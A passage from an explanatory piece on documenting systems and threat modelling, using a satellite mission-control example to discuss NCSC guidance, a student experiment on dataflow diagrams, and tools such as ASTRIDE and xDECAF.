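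Few organisations can document everything at once, so NCSC suggests starting with systems whose failure would do the most harm, those that outside companies can reconfigure or control, and those with many external connections. Mission control would qualify on all three. NCSC also advises caution with active scanning, in which a program sends messages to every device to see which ones respond. Old equipment may freeze or crash under the load, so the organisation should test the method first. Passive monitoring only observes existing traffic, so it is safer for a satellite that nobody can restart by hand.

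The organisation then has to validate what it has collected. The guidance lists four factors, which the satellite team could turn into questions.

| Factor | Question for the satellite team |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Does the record include the supplier's link and flows 19 to 21, or is it still a draft? |
| Accuracy | Does the engineer who maintains the command checker agree with the drawing of it? |
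| Consistency | Do the drawing, the firewall rules and a month of traffic agree? |
| Age | Has anyone updated mission control since the date on the drawing? |

NCSC recommends that experts confirm that the documents match their understanding of the system. This is a weaker test of accuracy than it looks, because an expert can be wrong and may well have drawn the diagram. The same mistake could then affect both the diagram and the check, as it did when the planner and the checker both relied on the wrong mass for the satellite. Comparing the diagram with traffic or configuration is a stronger test, because those sources don't depend on what anyone believes.

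After validation, every change to the system should go through a review and approval process that also updates the record. Version control keeps earlier editions, so an assessor can see what changed and when. If monitoring later finds a connection that isn't in the record, staff have to establish whether it is a planned change that nobody recorded or an intruder. These mismatches help the team detect attacks only if the record is accurate, because an outdated diagram constantly differs from the actual traffic.

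The record, like a maintenance diagram, would also help an attacker. NCSC calls it a high-value target and warns that industrial equipment stays in service for so long that stolen information remains useful for years. It is also concerned about aggregation, where facts that are harmless separately become dangerous together. For example, the values in the satellite's limits file show which burns the command checker will accept, and the contact schedule shows when nobody on the ground can intervene. An intruder with both could choose a wasteful burn that passes the checker and send the command just before the longest gap in contact.

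NCSC advises organisations to include this in their threat modelling by working out which information each attack would need. The satellite team could keep its keys out of the record and store the limits separately from the diagrams. An assessor could read the complete record at the mission's offices without taking a copy.

### Whether an accurate diagram helps its readers

Abi-Antoun and colleagues report that just drawing a diagram often makes several security flaws apparent to the developers. An assessor who receives a finished diagram does not get this benefit, and neither does a team that generates its diagram with a tool.

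*How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether diagrams help readers. The participants were 24 master's students on a software security course, with moderate experience of analysing code and about a year of work experience on average. They attended two weekly sessions, each with six questions about a different but similar microservice application. Everyone had the application's source code and a short description. Half the students also received a data-flow diagram in the first week, and the other half received one in the second. The diagrams included security annotations and references to the relevant lines of code.

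| Measure | Without a diagram | With a diagram |
|---|---|---|
| All six questions, out of 9 points | 4.79 | 6.75 |
| Which services does this one connect to? (2 points) | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| Are these connections encrypted? (2 points) | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| Which service handles authorisation? (1 point) | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Correct evidence for the answers, out of 9 points | 3.08 | 2.71 |
| Average time | 34 minutes | 35 minutes |

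The overall score was 41% higher with a diagram, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0025). Much of the gain came from the question about connections, the only individual question with a statistically significant improvement. To answer it from the code, students had to recognise three different ways a Java program can contact another service, whereas with the diagram they could follow the arrows. The diagram helped least with identifying the service that handled authorisation, because the answer was already obvious from the "auth" in its name.

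With a diagram, the students gave more correct answers but were no better at pointing to the code that proved them. The small decline in evidence scores in the table could easily be chance. Students who used the line references for most questions scored about four times as high on evidence as those who used them less, but they chose to use the references, so they may simply have been more careful. Still, an auditor has to justify each finding, so a diagram without such references would be of limited use.

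The researchers used a statistical test meant for two separate groups, although the same 24 students took part in both conditions. A paired test would have suited the design better, but it would probably not have reversed such a large difference. A more important limitation is that every diagram in the experiment was accurate, with no arrows missing, so the students had little reason to distrust what they read.

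The tool comparison gives an idea of what might happen then. Code2DFD found 83% of the real connections. If it missed connections independently of one another, a diagram straight from the tool would show all three of a service's connections in only this share of cases:

0.83³ ≈ 0.57

A student who copied the arrows from such a diagram would give an incomplete answer 43% of the time and feel as confident in it as before.

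The right answer to the question about encryption was always no, but these diagrams have no way to show that something is missing. A plain arrow could mean that the connection has no encryption or that nobody checked. Schneider and colleagues consider this the hardest of the open problems they found, partly because someone has to decide which missing features are worth showing. Once it had examined flow 1, the satellite team could write "no signature check" beside it, and leave blank only the flows it had not examined.

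### Threat modelling by software

Answering questions about a system is only preparation for finding threats to it, and some researchers want software to find the threats as well. The 2006 Microsoft tool already had simple rules for this. For instance, if a flow had a higher level of trust than its source, the tool warned that the source could forge trusted data. But it did not check for repudiation or elevation of privilege, so it would have missed the remark about a second burn.

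*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) uses language models in place of rules. It extends STRIDE with a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. Three models that can interpret images each examine a picture of the system and list threats with suggested protections. A fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, compares the three lists and writes the final one.

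To train the image models, Bandara and colleagues generated about 1,200 diagrams automatically, with the threats and protections already labelled. They used two thirds for training and divided the rest equally between validation and testing. Their evaluation has three parts:

- They measured the loss, or how far a model's output is from the expected one, on the training and validation diagrams. It was higher on the validation diagrams, up to three times as high at some points. They read this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model partly memorises its training examples.
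- They showed example outputs. Before training, one model found a single threat in a sample diagram, prompt injection. After training, it found three and gave more detailed advice.
- They showed how gpt-oss combined the lists for one diagram.

Bandara and colleagues conclude that ASTRIDE significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification, but they report no precision or recall and no comparison with human analysts. Reporting three threats may be better than reporting one, but the examples don't show how many real threats the model still missed or how often it reports threats that don't exist. Even a high score on the test diagrams would have meant little, because the same process generated both the training and test diagrams.

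Another limit is that better models could not make up for what a diagram leaves out, because all three image models receive the same picture. Given the hasty drawing of the satellite, they might well find prompt injection on flow 1, but the drawing omits the supplier and so would not lead them to mention it. That one omission makes all three miss the threat, and gpt-oss cannot restore a threat that is on none of their lists.

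*xDECAF* (2026) describes software that follows the data along a diagram's arrows to see whether the diagram breaks a rule the analyst has written. The satellite team could write a rule that nothing from the warning service reaches flight control without passing the command checker. The same diagram and rule always give the same result, so an assessor can repeat the analysis, which Sion and colleagues thought plain diagrams did not allow. But the software cannot find a threat that nobody has written a rule for, and it depends on the diagram as much as ASTRIDE does.

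### Finding threats and judging a system

Finding more threats doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. Suppose the satellite faces 15 real threats, and two assessors have to decide whether its command checker is independent. One finds 12 threats but misses the supplier's link, and accepts the checker as independent. The other finds five, including the link, and rejects it. Recall, the usual measure, is 80% for the first assessor and 33% for the second, but only the second reached the right verdict.

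A long list of threats can make the decision harder. Twelve minor threats with twelve standard protections look like thorough work, so the assessor may feel that little remains to be found. A fair test has to count wrong rejections as well as wrong approvals, because an assessor who rejected every system would catch all the unsafe ones but be useless.

The student experiment did not measure threats or verdicts, and ASTRIDE's evaluation did not compare its lists with a human's. Researchers could study verdicts by planting a serious flaw in half of a set of systems and asking assessors whether each system is safe to operate. One group of assessors would have no diagram, another would have an accurate diagram, and a third would have a diagram that omits the flaw.

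Such a study would have to be larger than the student experiment. If 60% of verdicts were right without a diagram and 80% with one, the researchers would need about this many verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.2² ≈ 78

This assumes that every verdict comes from a different person, and few regulators could spare more than 200 assessors. Collecting several verdicts from each person would reduce the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because one person's mistakes tend to be similar. The third group would be the most informative, because if its members did worse than those without any diagram, a regulator would have reason to check a diagram against the system before showing it to assessors.
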